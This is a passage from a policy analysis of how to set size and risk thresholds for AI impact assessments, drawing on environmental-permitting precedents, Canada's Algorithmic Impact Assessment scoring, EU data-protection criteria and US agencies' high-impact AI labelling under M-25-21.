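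Without an assessment, the expected harm is p × h × N. The assessment averts the share e of it, so its expected benefit is p × h × e × N. Setting the benefit equal to C and solving for N gives the break-even size:

N* = C / (p × h × e)

To illustrate with invented values, suppose that an assessment costs $40,000, that 2% of deployments have a serious defect and that an assessment averts 25% of the harm. Each person affected then adds 0.5% (2% of 25%) of h, the average harm per person, to the expected benefit, so the break-even size is $8 million divided by h. That is 16,000 people if the average harm is $500, 400 people if it is $20,000, and 8 million people if it is $1.

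The average harm has to be calculated over the same people who are counted. If a defective hiring screen costs one applicant in 40 a job worth $20,000, the average harm across all applicants is $500. In the fraud system, suppose a defect causes 4,000 wrong flags that each cost a claimant $20,000 in lost benefits and unpaid rent. An official could compare those 4,000 people with the break-even size of 400, or spread the harm over all 200,000 claimants, for an average of $400 and a break-even size of 20,000. Either way, the deployment is ten times the break-even size. Multiplying $20,000 by all 200,000 claimants would overstate the benefit of an assessment by a factor of fifty.

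| Deployment | People counted | Average harm if defective | Break-even size | Expected benefit of a $40,000 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | 50 employees | $1 | 8 million | $0.25 |
| Hiring screen | 30,000 applicants | $500 | 16,000 | $75,000 |
| Fraud flag | 4,000 wrongly flagged claimants | $20,000 | 400 | $400,000 |
| Shop chatbot | 5 million users | $1 | 8 million | $25,000 |

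Now suppose a legislator requires an assessment of every deployment that affects more than a million people, regardless of harm. Of the four deployments, only the chatbot would need one, and its assessment would cost $15,000 more than it is expected to save. The hiring screen and the fraud system would be exempt, although assessing both would cost $80,000 and avert an expected $475,000 of harm. Lowering the threshold to 30,000 people would cover them, but it would also cover every shop chatbot with 30,000 users, and each of those assessments would cost $40,000 to avert about $150 of harm.

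### How far to trust the formula

The result for the hiring screen is sensitive to the estimate of average harm. An economist could object that when the software wrongly rejects one applicant, another gets the job, so society loses less than the rejected person does. If that cuts the average harm from $500 to $250, the break-even size doubles to 32,000 applicants, and the employer with 30,000 falls just below it. Whether to count the hired person's gain is partly a moral question, especially if the software keeps rejecting the same group of people.

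The chance of a defect is also a guess. The break-even size for hiring is 64,000 if that chance is 0.5% and 4,000 if it is 8%, a factor of 16. The harm per person varies far more, by a factor of 20,000 between the chatbot and a wrong fraud flag. A legislator who can estimate only one of the two should therefore estimate the harm, and should set a separate size threshold for each broad level of harm.

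British Columbia already does this for factories. Under the Government of British Columbia's *Reviewable Projects Regulation* (2019), a new chemical plant needs an environmental assessment if it can produce 100,000 tonnes a year. If the product is explosive, corrosive, poisonous or dangerous in certain other ways, the line is 5,000 tonnes. In terms of the formula, all else equal, the province treats a tonne of the dangerous product as 20 times as harmful. New tyre factories and lead-acid battery plants need an assessment whatever their size.

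The share of harm that an assessment averts may be the hardest term to estimate. If nobody acts on the assessment, the share is zero and no deployment is large enough to justify the cost. The cost is easier to control. If employers can reuse a vendor's study of the product, each may have to do only 30% of the work, for about $12,000. If the vendor's study and the employer's added work together avert as much harm as a separate full study, the break-even size for hiring falls from 16,000 applicants to about 4,800. Sharing studies would therefore save large employers money and also justify covering smaller ones.

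The formula handles some harms badly. A false arrest is hard to price, and an average doesn't show whether the losses fall on people who can bear them. The formula also treats each deployment as independent, so it misses the added harm when the same model rejects an applicant at 400 employers. These are reasons to set the line lower than the formula would put it.

But the threshold doesn't have to be exact. An employer with 14,000 applicants is below the break-even size of 16,000, and an assessment would cost $40,000 to avert $35,000 of expected harm. If the law covered that employer anyway, society would lose only about $5,000. A round number like 15,000 is therefore good enough, though an error of a factor of ten would matter.

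Governments often choose such numbers with less arithmetic than this. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Infrastructure Planning (Onshore Wind and Solar Generating Stations) Order 2025* (2025) reports that the UK government's impact assessment for a proposed new size limit for solar farms explained "qualitatively" the need to balance lower costs against proper scrutiny. The committee, which reviews impact assessments, still considered the evidence sufficient. If legislators write down even rough values for the four terms, critics can dispute specific values.

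### How firms crowd below a line

Wherever the threshold is set, some firms will change their plans to stay below it. Bunching differs from project splitting because the firm keeps the project whole but makes it smaller or makes it look smaller.

Under the US Clean Air Act, a factory becomes a "major source" when its potential emissions of a pollutant reach a threshold, usually 100 tons a year. It then faces stricter standards, more frequent permit renewals and more inspections. The threshold is 25 tons in areas with extremely polluted air and 10 in part of southern California. Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker collected permit data on 46,348 plants in nine states for *Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (2025). About 82% of their observations fall under the 100-ton line.

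They found substantial bunching, with many large firms shrinking to avoid regulation. Their fitted model implies that, apart from random variation, no plant would choose a potential between 100 and about 124 tons. Plants above the line also face more enforcement, by about half a standard deviation on an index of inspections, violations and penalties, so firms may be shrinking to avoid enforcement as much as the cost of complying with the rules.

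It isn't yet clear whether this bunching is bad. The threshold applies to potential emissions, which engineers calculate from a plant's design, its pollution controls and any limits on its operating hours. Bunching serves the law's purpose if plants get below 100 tons by installing better filters, but not if they do so by using favorable assumptions in the calculation. Ozaltun and colleagues describe the calculation as hard but not impossible to manipulate, and plants near the threshold emit only about a fifth of their potential. Their September 2025 results don't settle how large the environmental benefit is, and nearly half of their observations come from Illinois.

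English solar farms give a clearer example of waste. From 2008, a solar farm above 50 megawatts counted as a nationally significant project and needed a government minister's consent, while local councils decided on smaller ones. In figures published by IPE Real Assets, the property firm Savills counted 1,844 solar projects between 2010 and 2024 that had planning permission or were waiting for a decision. Only 12 were above 50 megawatts, and the smallest of those was 138 megawatts. Solar Energy UK's *Solar industry welcomes English planning reforms* (2024) counted 174 farms, built or planned, at 49.9 megawatts and none between 50 and 99.9.

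Developers had good reasons to stop there. Frankham X Alpaca Communications' *6 months on* (2026), by two consultancies, estimates that national consent typically took three to four and a half years, compared with 12 to 18 months for council approval at the first attempt. National consent for a farm just over the line typically cost between £750,000 and £2 million. The council's planning fee for the same farm would be about £183,000, but that excludes the developer's other costs, so the true gap is smaller.

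Building a smaller solar farm doesn't protect anyone from pollution, as a factory's filter does. A developer with permission to feed 75 megawatts into the grid might build 50 and leave a third of the connection unused. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament, the energy minister Lord Hunt acknowledged that the threshold was distorting the market. Lord Teverson, an opposition peer, said the owners of the solar farms he visited always gave their capacity as 49.5 megawatts.

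The threshold rose to 100 megawatts on 31 December 2025, according to Mills & Reeve's *Solar NSIP threshold raised to 100MW* (2026), and projects now seem to be bunching there. Of seven early projects that Frankham X Alpaca Communications list, five have capacities of 98 to 100 megawatts. The other two, at 55 and 60 megawatts, are sizes that developers had avoided under the old rule. Seven examples can't establish how common bunching is at the new threshold, but they suggest that raising a threshold moves the bunching while letting some projects reach a more sensible size.

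### How much bunching to expect from AI deployers

A deployer will shrink a deployment to avoid an assessment if shrinking it costs less than the assessment. Suppose the line for hiring is 16,000 applicants and the software saves an employer $5 of a recruiter's time on each application. If an assessment costs $40,000, an employer could have recruiters read up to 8,000 applications without the software before their time cost more than the assessment. Employers with up to 24,000 applicants would therefore have a reason to hold the automated count at 16,000. In general, deployers have a reason to bunch at the line if they would otherwise exceed it by no more than the cost of the assessment divided by the value of automating one more case.

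Whether this is a problem depends on what happens to the other 8,000 applicants. If recruiters read their applications properly, the law has reduced the number of people exposed to an unassessed system. If the employer closes the vacancy early, those people lose their chance to apply. The employer could also keep using the software on everyone and report a lower number, for instance by leaving out people who didn't finish the online form. Regulators can detect this underreporting only if they know to compare the reported count with the employer's records or the vendor's bills.

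### A notification band below the line

In British Columbia, developers must notify the province of projects that fall just below the thresholds for an assessment. For most numerical thresholds, this duty starts 15% below the threshold. A chemical plant with an ordinary product, for example, needs an assessment from 100,000 tonnes a year, so its developer must notify the province from 85,000 tonnes. The environment minister can then require an assessment.

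The same 15% band would have covered the 174 English solar farms at 49.9 megawatts, because it would have started at 42.5. It would also cover the five recent projects close to 100 megawatts. If the line were 16,000 applicants, employers would have to notify the regulator once they reached 13,600.

Firms could instead stay just below the band to avoid filing a notice, but they would gain much less by doing so, because a notice costs much less than an assessment. If a notice takes $100 of staff time, an employer that saves $5 per automated application would give up automating at most 20 applications to avoid it. The notices also give the regulator data on how many deployments are just below the line, which it would otherwise have to collect through inspections.

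The band relies on deployers to report honestly, and a firm willing to understate its numbers by 10% may be willing to understate them by 20%. It also depends on a regulator with the time to read the notices and the power to act on them. British Columbia partly addresses the problem of false or misleading measures by using several. A project must send a notice, whatever its production capacity, if it will employ at least 250 people at its peak or emit at least 125,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. An AI law could similarly require a notice from any deployer that pays a vendor more than a certain amount for a covered use.

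### Overrides for small but sensitive cases

A size threshold needs exceptions for small projects in sensitive locations. In British Columbia, a project of a listed type that falls below its production threshold still needs an assessment if part of it lies in a protected area and it will have a significant adverse effect there. So does one that emits at least 380,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, or that clears at least 600 hectares of land, with some exceptions.

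Some of these overrides are more predictable than others. A company can calculate its emissions and look up the answer, but deciding whether an effect in a protected area is "significant" requires judgement. For AI, the equivalent of a protected area is a group of people whom an error would harm unusually badly. A hospital that uses software to help decide which of 600 patients to refer for a transplant is far below the line of 16,000, but if the average harm from a defect is $20,000 per patient, it is above the break-even size of 400. An override that names transplant referrals would be easier to apply than one that covers "vulnerable people", but it would miss more cases.

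### Duties that grow in steps

Bunching is worst where one more applicant triggers the whole cost of a full assessment. Adding a middle tier reduces this problem only slightly. Suppose a short assessment costs $2,000 and averts 10% of the harm, so that for hiring it breaks even at 2,000 applicants. The full assessment then costs $38,000 more and averts another 15% of the harm, so the extra work breaks even at about 25,000 applicants instead of 16,000. The middle tier covers many more employers and rightly raises the line for the full assessment. But crossing that line still adds $38,000 in costs, so the incentive to stay below it is almost as strong as before.

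Smaller steps would help more. If the required work grew by $10,000 at a time, for example by requiring tests on more groups of applicants as the total rises, each step would tempt employers to hold back at most 2,000 applications. But the law would be more complicated, with more thresholds for firms to misunderstand and regulators to check. Keeping one form and increasing only the number of tests could reduce that complexity.

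Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when a deployment shrinks. Under a January 2026 rule on hazardous air pollutants, a US factory can leave the "major" category if it reduces its emissions and potential emissions below the threshold, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. The rule rewards factories for cutting emissions, but it can also free a factory just under the threshold from controls that had kept its emissions much lower. The Digital Services Act is more cautious and requires a platform to stay below 45 million users for a full year before it leaves the top tier. A similar waiting period would suit AI deployments, since an employer's number of applicants can fall one year and recover the next.

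### Keeping the line up to date

The 50-megawatt limit for solar farms became outdated because it was based on power output, while neighbours and farmers care mostly about how much land a farm covers. As panels improved, a farm of the same area produced more power, so medium-sized farms came to be classed as nationally important projects. A limit in hectares would have stayed suitable for much longer. The choice of number was also partly arbitrary. The government first suggested 150 megawatts before settling on 100, while the limit in Wales is 350, according to a UK government policy paper.

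Automatic indexation can correct some kinds of drift. The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users is about 10% of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes enough. A revenue threshold needs an inflation adjustment, because with 3% annual inflation, $500 million will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years. A threshold based on the number of people affected doesn't need this adjustment, because inflation raises both the cost of an assessment and the dollar value of the harm. The number of people at which an assessment is worth its cost therefore stays the same.

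Training compute is the hardest measure to set a threshold for. The compute used to train the leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that pace, a leading model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, would have used one sixty-fourth as much compute as the leading models three years later. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, even though tens of models were about to cross it, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The amendments of July 2026 did not change the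 threshold.

Raising the line as the largest models grow would keep the number of regulated models small, but a model doesn't become safer because a rival has trained a bigger one. If 10²⁵ operations were enough to create a serious risk in 2023, they probably still are, and better algorithms may have increased what a developer can do with them. The case for raising the line needs evidence that models of that size are less dangerous than legislators feared, or that society has become better at coping with them.

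*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best. Unlike a fixed number, this definition updates itself, but a developer can't be sure whether its model will be covered until it knows how well its competitors' models perform. The proposal acknowledges that time-based thresholds have problems. An employer planning a hiring screen needs to know before launch whether it owes an assessment, so a threshold set at a fixed number of applicants would serve it better, with officials reviewing the threshold every few years.

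## Sorting deployments by risk

A legislator who wants a separate size threshold for each level of harm needs a way to assign each deployment to a level. Canada's government adds up points from a questionnaire. European data protection authorities count warning signs. The US government presumes that certain uses are risky and lets an agency argue otherwise. In all three systems, the organisation that wants to use the software makes the first decision. Self-classification costs little, and the organisation usually knows the software best, but choosing a higher level also means more work for it.

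### Canada's questionnaire

Before a Canadian federal department automates an administrative decision, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers are scored in points, and the risk points add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.

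| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, and are scored separately, up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of those points (62 or more) gets 15% off its raw score, with no partial reduction for scoring less. The final percentage determines the level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above that.

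The main duties at each level come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The table follows the version that took effect in April 2023, which the government has since amended.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Levels III and IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One qualified expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | Two qualified experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
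| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever clients use the service | The same, plus a public description of the system |
| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A person makes the final decision |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Individual explanation of every refusal | Individual explanation of every refusal |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department at Level III, Treasury Board at Level IV |

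The line between Levels II and III matters most, because software may not make the final decision at Level III or above. The mitigation discount moves any system with a raw score from 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II. For example, a raw score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, but the discount lowers it to about 81, or 48%. A department can therefore qualify to automate the final decision by keeping good audit trails and consulting the right offices.

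There is a reasonable case for the discount, since a route of appeal reduces the harm from a wrong decision. But the discount applies either in full or not at all. When Public Services and Procurement Canada assessed one of its systems on an older version of the questionnaire, the system scored 37 of the 46 mitigation points then available, just over 80%, and its impact score fell from 54 to 46. With one mitigation point fewer, the impact score would have stayed at 54, although both scores were in Level II.

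Adding up points also lets harmless data offset a harmful decision. A system with the maximum score on every question about the decision and its impact would have 60 points, or 36%, and would need 27 more from the other areas to reach Level III. The data questions are worth 55, so a system's data can affect its level nearly as much as what it does to people.

Officials who don't know the answer to a question in Canada's questionnaire must choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never checked something can therefore appear safer than one that checked and found a problem. Under NEPA, by contrast, doubt about a project's effects leads to more study.

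### Scoring the fraud flag

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists the points for every answer about a real benefits system under the older version of the questionnaire, which had a maximum score of 126. We can use those points to score the hypothetical system that checks 200,000 benefit claimants for fraud. Where they leave gaps, we assume that each step up a four-step scale adds one point and that a "yes" about vulnerable clients or very high stakes adds three, the same as a "yes" to the neighbouring question about public scrutiny.

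| Question | Cautious answer | Points | Favourable answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens without the system? | Slower service | 2 | Slower service | 2 |
| Intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | Yes | 3 | No | 0 |
| Particularly vulnerable clients? | Yes | 3 | No | 0 |
| Very high stakes? | Yes | 3 | No | 0 |
| Type of decision | Social assistance | 1 | Social assistance | 1 |
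| Degree of automation | Partial | 2 | Partial | 2 |
| Can the agency undo the effects? | Likely | 2 | Yes | 1 |
| How long do the effects last? | Months | 2 | Months | 2 |
| Effects on rights, on dignity and on health | Moderate for all three | 6 | Moderate for all three | 6 |
| Economic effects | High | 3 | Moderate | 2 |
| Environmental effects | Little or none | 1 | Little or none | 1 |
| Personal data, used to decide about the same people? | Yes | 6 | Yes | 6 |
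| Several data sources? | Yes | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Connection to other IT systems? | Yes | 4 | No | 0 |
| Security class, control and collection of the data | Lowest option for each | 4 | Lowest option for each | 4 |
| **Total** | | **46** | | **31** |

The cautious answers give 37%, well inside Level II. Changing only six of them to the favourable answers lowers the result to 25%, which is Level I. The agency would then no longer need to get an outside review, tell claimants that software is checking them, or explain each refusal individually.

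An official could defend most of the six answers. They could argue that the effect is reversible because the agency can repay a wrongly stopped benefit, and that the system might not "connect" to anything if staff move the data in a file once a week. Employment and Social Development Canada set a precedent for the answers about vulnerability and stakes when it answered "no" to both questions for people claiming unemployment benefits.

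The department's own system was even closer to the threshold. It predicts whether recalculating an old claim would change the benefit, so that staff can close the claims where it wouldn't. It scored 30, or 24%, which put it in Level I. In an earlier assessment of a very similar model, also titled *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the department said the project was under intense public scrutiny, which added three points. In the later assessment, it said the project wasn't. The earlier answer would have raised the score to 33, or 26%, and put the system in Level II.

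This doesn't look like manipulation, because between the two assessments the department also changed its answer about connections to other IT systems from "no" to "yes", which added four points to its risk score. The later form is inconsistent, since it also earns a mitigation point for having no connections to any other system. Level I may well be right, as the earlier assessment put the median loss from a wrongly closed claim at only $300. But if honest officials can change a system's level by answering one vague question differently, an official who wants to change it can do so easily. According to the Government of Canada, the weights are in the tool's public source code, so anyone can work out how an answer will affect the score before giving it.

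The Secretariat has since improved several questions. Departments now estimate the impact a decision "could" have, rather than the impact it "will likely" have, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). A new question covers the harm to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, which is the main danger of a fraud flag. Another covers the proportion of clients the system will apply to, but not the number, so a system for 600 patients and one for 200,000 claimants can get the same answer.

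*The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an early workshop proposal by the tool's designers, identifies scoring as their greatest challenge. Still, a questionnaire gives critics something specific to dispute. Nobody could have compared the two benefits assessments if the department had published only the words "low risk".

### Nine warning signs

In 2017, the EU's national data protection authorities jointly issued guidelines with nine criteria for identifying uses of personal data risky enough to need a data protection impact assessment. Under the guidelines, an organisation whose plans meet two criteria should usually write an assessment. Meeting one can be enough, and an organisation that meets two or more can decide against an assessment if it documents its reasons.

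The table applies the criteria to the four hypothetical deployments. It assumes that the 50-person firm's documents include personal data about its staff, whom the guidelines treat as vulnerable because employees can't easily refuse their employer.

| Criterion | Document search | Hiring screen | Fraud flag | Shop chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring of people | No | Yes | Yes | No |
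| Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | No | Yes | No | No |
| Systematic monitoring | No | No | No | No |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | No | No | Yes | No |
| Large scale | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Matching or combining datasets | No | No | Yes | No |
| Vulnerable people | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| New technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can keep people from a right, service or contract | No | Yes | Yes | No |
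| **Total** | **2** | **5** | **7** | **2** |

The totals rank the deployments sensibly, but all four have at least two signs, so the rule of two recommends an assessment for every one. The "new technology" sign causes much of this problem. If every AI system counts as new, a system needs only one more sign to reach two, and almost any workplace tool has one. If AI search stops counting as new once most offices have it, the document search drops to one sign even though its risk hasn't changed.

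A legislator could use the totals to set several tiers, for example a short assessment at two signs and a full one at five. But the signs overlap, so a deployment with one danger counted three times would outrank one with two separate dangers. The hiring screen gets three of its five signs because it scores people, rejects some of them automatically and so keeps them from an employment contract, which is all one fact about the software. The signs also have equal weight, whether the possible harm is an annoying email or a lost home.

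Counting is quick, though. A manager can go through nine criteria in ten minutes, while Canada's questionnaire works best with a team of specialists. A count is therefore suitable for finding deployments that need a closer look, but much less suitable for deciding how thorough that look should be.

### The American presumption

US federal agencies follow Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum known as M-25-21. Russell Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. A use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six things:

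- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and similar programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information.

A use can meet the definition of high-impact even if a person oversees the decision. The memorandum lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, predicting crime, screening applicants for federal jobs, risk assessments of immigrants, and detecting fraud in government services. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a use doesn't meet the definition. The budget office may ask to see the explanation, and the agency must publish a summary. The EU's AI Act has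 a comparable exemption for systems on its high-risk list.

For each high-impact use, the agency must:

1. test the system before deploying it;
2. write an impact assessment, have someone who did not work on the system review it, and have an official sign to accept the risk;
3. monitor the system for harm;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
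6. offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
7. give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

An agency that didn't have these practices in place by 3 April 2026 had to stop using the system. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations, but must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, but the memorandum doesn't set a maximum number of people or months.

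Presuming that listed uses are high-impact avoids two of the problems with scoring. Harmless data can't offset a harmful decision, and an official who knows nothing about a system still has to start by assuming it is risky. The list is also quick to apply. It includes detecting benefit fraud, so the fraud flag starts out as high-impact without any arithmetic.

But the wording undermines the list, because the presumption applies only to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, and that is usually the point in dispute. The benefits agency could say that its software only suggests whom to investigate and that an investigator makes the decision. The fraud flag might then fall outside the presumption, leaving the agency nothing to rebut, even though the software determined which 4,000 of 200,000 claimants would have to defend themselves.

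Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, proposed a simpler test to the news site FedScoop, based on whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Canada uses a similar test to determine which systems are in scope. Friedler's test would cover more systems, but officials could also apply it from the design alone.

### What agencies declared

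Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and labelled 445 of them (12%) high-impact. They listed another 110 as presumed high-impact but not actually high-impact. These figures come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which is built from the budget office's data file and leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

Some of the 445 may not have been in a presumed category, so the 110 rebuttals make up at least 20% of the uses that started with the presumption. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that many agencies gave as their reason that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. She called the definition extremely narrow.

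The labels vary enormously between agencies:

| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Department of Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Department of Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Department of Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

The agencies do different work, which explains part of this. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, and NASA told FedScoop that most of its systems were still in research. It is harder to believe that the government's main health department has only two high-impact uses among 447. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) reports that most entries describe a use in about a sentence, so the public can't easily check. It also criticises agencies for applying the high-impact label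 inconsistently.

The inventory also has large gaps on safeguards. The Brookings Institution's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required information. For each required practice, about 71% of the 445 entries give no information, and only 16 report an established appeal process. Those figures overstate the gaps because many of the 445 were pilots or still in development, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* required these fields only for fully deployed high-impact uses. An agency may have done the work and left a field blank, but outsiders then have no evidence that it did.

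### What happened at the deadline

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around 3 April 2026 and compared their old and new inventories. The results fall into several groups (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Completed the safeguard fields | Veterans Affairs, for 90 deployed high-impact uses |
| Stopped or rolled back a use | Veterans Affairs moved four uses back to development or retired them; the State Department retired one that had been a pilot |
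| Removed the high-impact label | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for a records management system; the Department of Energy, for Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
| Kept a use with safeguards missing | NASA had not finished an independent review of its one high-impact use; the EPA's remaining deployed use did not yet meet every requirement |
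| Posted no update and did not reply | Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce |

Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. It is also one of the agencies where the safeguards matter most, because its officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs.

The memorandum requires agencies to stop using a system that lacks safeguards, so the four rollbacks at Veterans Affairs are arguably a success. Removing the label, by contrast, lets the agency keep using the same software without having to follow any of the seven practices.

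Agencies rarely used waivers, the official exemption from required practices. FedScoop found one in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy had waived the independent review of a document search tool. The department didn't classify that tool as high-impact, so it apparently didn't need the waiver. Agencies have little reason to ask for a waiver when they can relabel a system instead. A waiver covers only particular practices and requires a risk assessment, a report to the budget office and a new certification every year, while a lower label exempts the system from all seven practices and requires one written explanation.

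### Honest corrections or convenient ones

The innocent explanation is that the first labels were wrong. Agencies had to sort hundreds of uses under a new definition, and cautious officials might well have marked any doubtful use as high-impact. A deadline then gave agencies a reason to review those labels. The Department of Justice (2025) had already said, under the previous rules, that it would keep reassessing its risk labels.

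This explanation is a fairly good fit for the cases FedScoop named. Copilot for Microsoft 365 is an office assistant, and the budget office's reporting guidance lists drafting documents, summarising reports and searching agency information among the routine uses that agencies may report collectively. A records management system could also be harmless. Copilot Studio is harder to classify, because staff use it to build AI assistants. One assistant might answer questions about parking and another might screen job applicants, so a single label for the whole product can't be right for both.

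The timing suggests that agencies weren't only correcting mistakes. The EPA first released its inventory in February, and its revised file is dated 7 April, four days after the deadline, according to the EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026). Corrections should also have moved some uses to a higher risk category, and FedScoop didn't report any such changes. But it named only three relabelled uses, too few to establish a pattern.

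Brookings used a larger sample, matching more than 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of the uses that agencies labelled risky in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Only eight of the other uses moved up, although that group was about four times as large. At first sight, this looks like strong evidence of a bias towards lower labels.

However, the definition had narrowed in the meantime. The 2024 rules covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the 2025 rules covered only AI that was the principal basis for the outcome. Honest officials applying the narrower test would also have moved many more uses down than up, and more than half of the downgrades cited this change. The Brookings figures therefore don't distinguish the effect of an incentive from that of the new rule.

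Nine of the 32 uses that the new rule no longer covers were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, including software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. An agent makes the final decision, so the software may not be the principal basis for any decision. But a threat ranked near the bottom may wait for days, just as no one may ever read the applications that the hiring screen ranks lowest. In cases like these, the definition seems to be a bigger problem than dishonesty.

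The named corrections at the deadline were probably mostly reasonable. The incentive to relabel is real, but nobody has measured its effect. A fairly cheap study could do so by having outside reviewers classify a random sample of the 110 rebutted uses, along with some that kept the label, without knowing the agencies' decisions. If the agencies removed labels mainly to avoid work, the reviewers should disagree with them most often about uses that lacked safeguards.

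### Making the lower label harder to choose

Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer both promotes the use of AI and oversees decisions about which uses are high-impact. Someone whose success depends on adoption will tend to be persuaded by arguments that a use is not high-impact. An AI law could let the deployer, which has the facts, make the first classification but require a second signature from an official with no stake in the project, such as the head of the privacy office. A small company may not have such an official, so the regulator could instead review a sample of small companies' classifications.

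The law should also give the highest score to any question about harm that a deployer can't answer, until the deployer finds the answer, or at least put the deployment in the middle tier, as under NEPA. This would give deployers a reason to investigate, but it would require some unnecessary short assessments, mostly of new systems that nobody has studied.

The three methods also work better together. A short list of uses, such as hiring and benefit fraud, could start in the top risk tier. A count of warning signs could pick out unlisted deployments that need a closer look, and a questionnaire could then sort those into tiers. To keep other answers from offsetting a serious danger, the law could set a minimum level for certain answers. For example, if a wrong output could lead to someone losing their home or job, the deployment would go to at least Level III, whatever it scored on databases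 and audit trails.

With that minimum, the fraud agency's six favourable answers would no longer be enough. The agency would also have to state in writing that a wrong flag can't cause a claimant to lose their home, and a journalist or a court could check that statement against what happened to the 4,000 people it flagged.

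## Choosing which categories to exclude

Under the two-warning-sign rule, even the 50-person firm should assess its document search, which hardly needs it. A categorical exclusion would spare the firm from both counting warning signs and doing the assessment. But the regulator then has to judge the whole type of deployment correctly, since nobody will look closely at most individual cases.

### How a US agency makes an exclusion

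In April 2026 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality replaced its guidance on exclusions under NEPA. The council's chairman, Katherine Scarlett (2026), in *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions*, sets out three steps for making a new one. The agency:

1. writes a "substantiation record", which contains its evidence that the actions normally have no significant environmental effect;
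2. consults the council, typically for 30 days;
3. publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, with the location of the record.

The guidance has no legal force of its own. It recommends that agencies provide evidence in proportion to an exclusion's likely effects, so an exclusion for buying office chairs may need a paragraph, while one for power lines may need much more. An agency can use several kinds of evidence, alone or together.

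| Evidence | How the agency uses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Past assessments | Points to environmental assessments of similar actions that ended in findings of no significant impact | Each finding is a prediction |
| Another agency's exclusion | Explains why the actions are similar, and copies the limits or explains why it doesn't need them | The original evidence may be thin |
| Expert judgement | Describes the experts' experience and methods | Outsiders can't easily check it |
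| Published research or data | Shows that the findings relate closely enough to the actions | The conditions may differ |

Past assessments also help an agency decide what limits to put on an exclusion. Scarlett recommends writing such limits into the text in plain language, such as less than half a square mile, less than a mile long, or only on previously disturbed ground. Suppose an agency has assessed 40 short power lines and found no significant impact for 37. If the other three all crossed wetlands, the exclusion should not cover lines that cross wetlands. If the 37 had no significant impact only because crews stayed away during the nesting season, the exclusion should cover only work outside that season.

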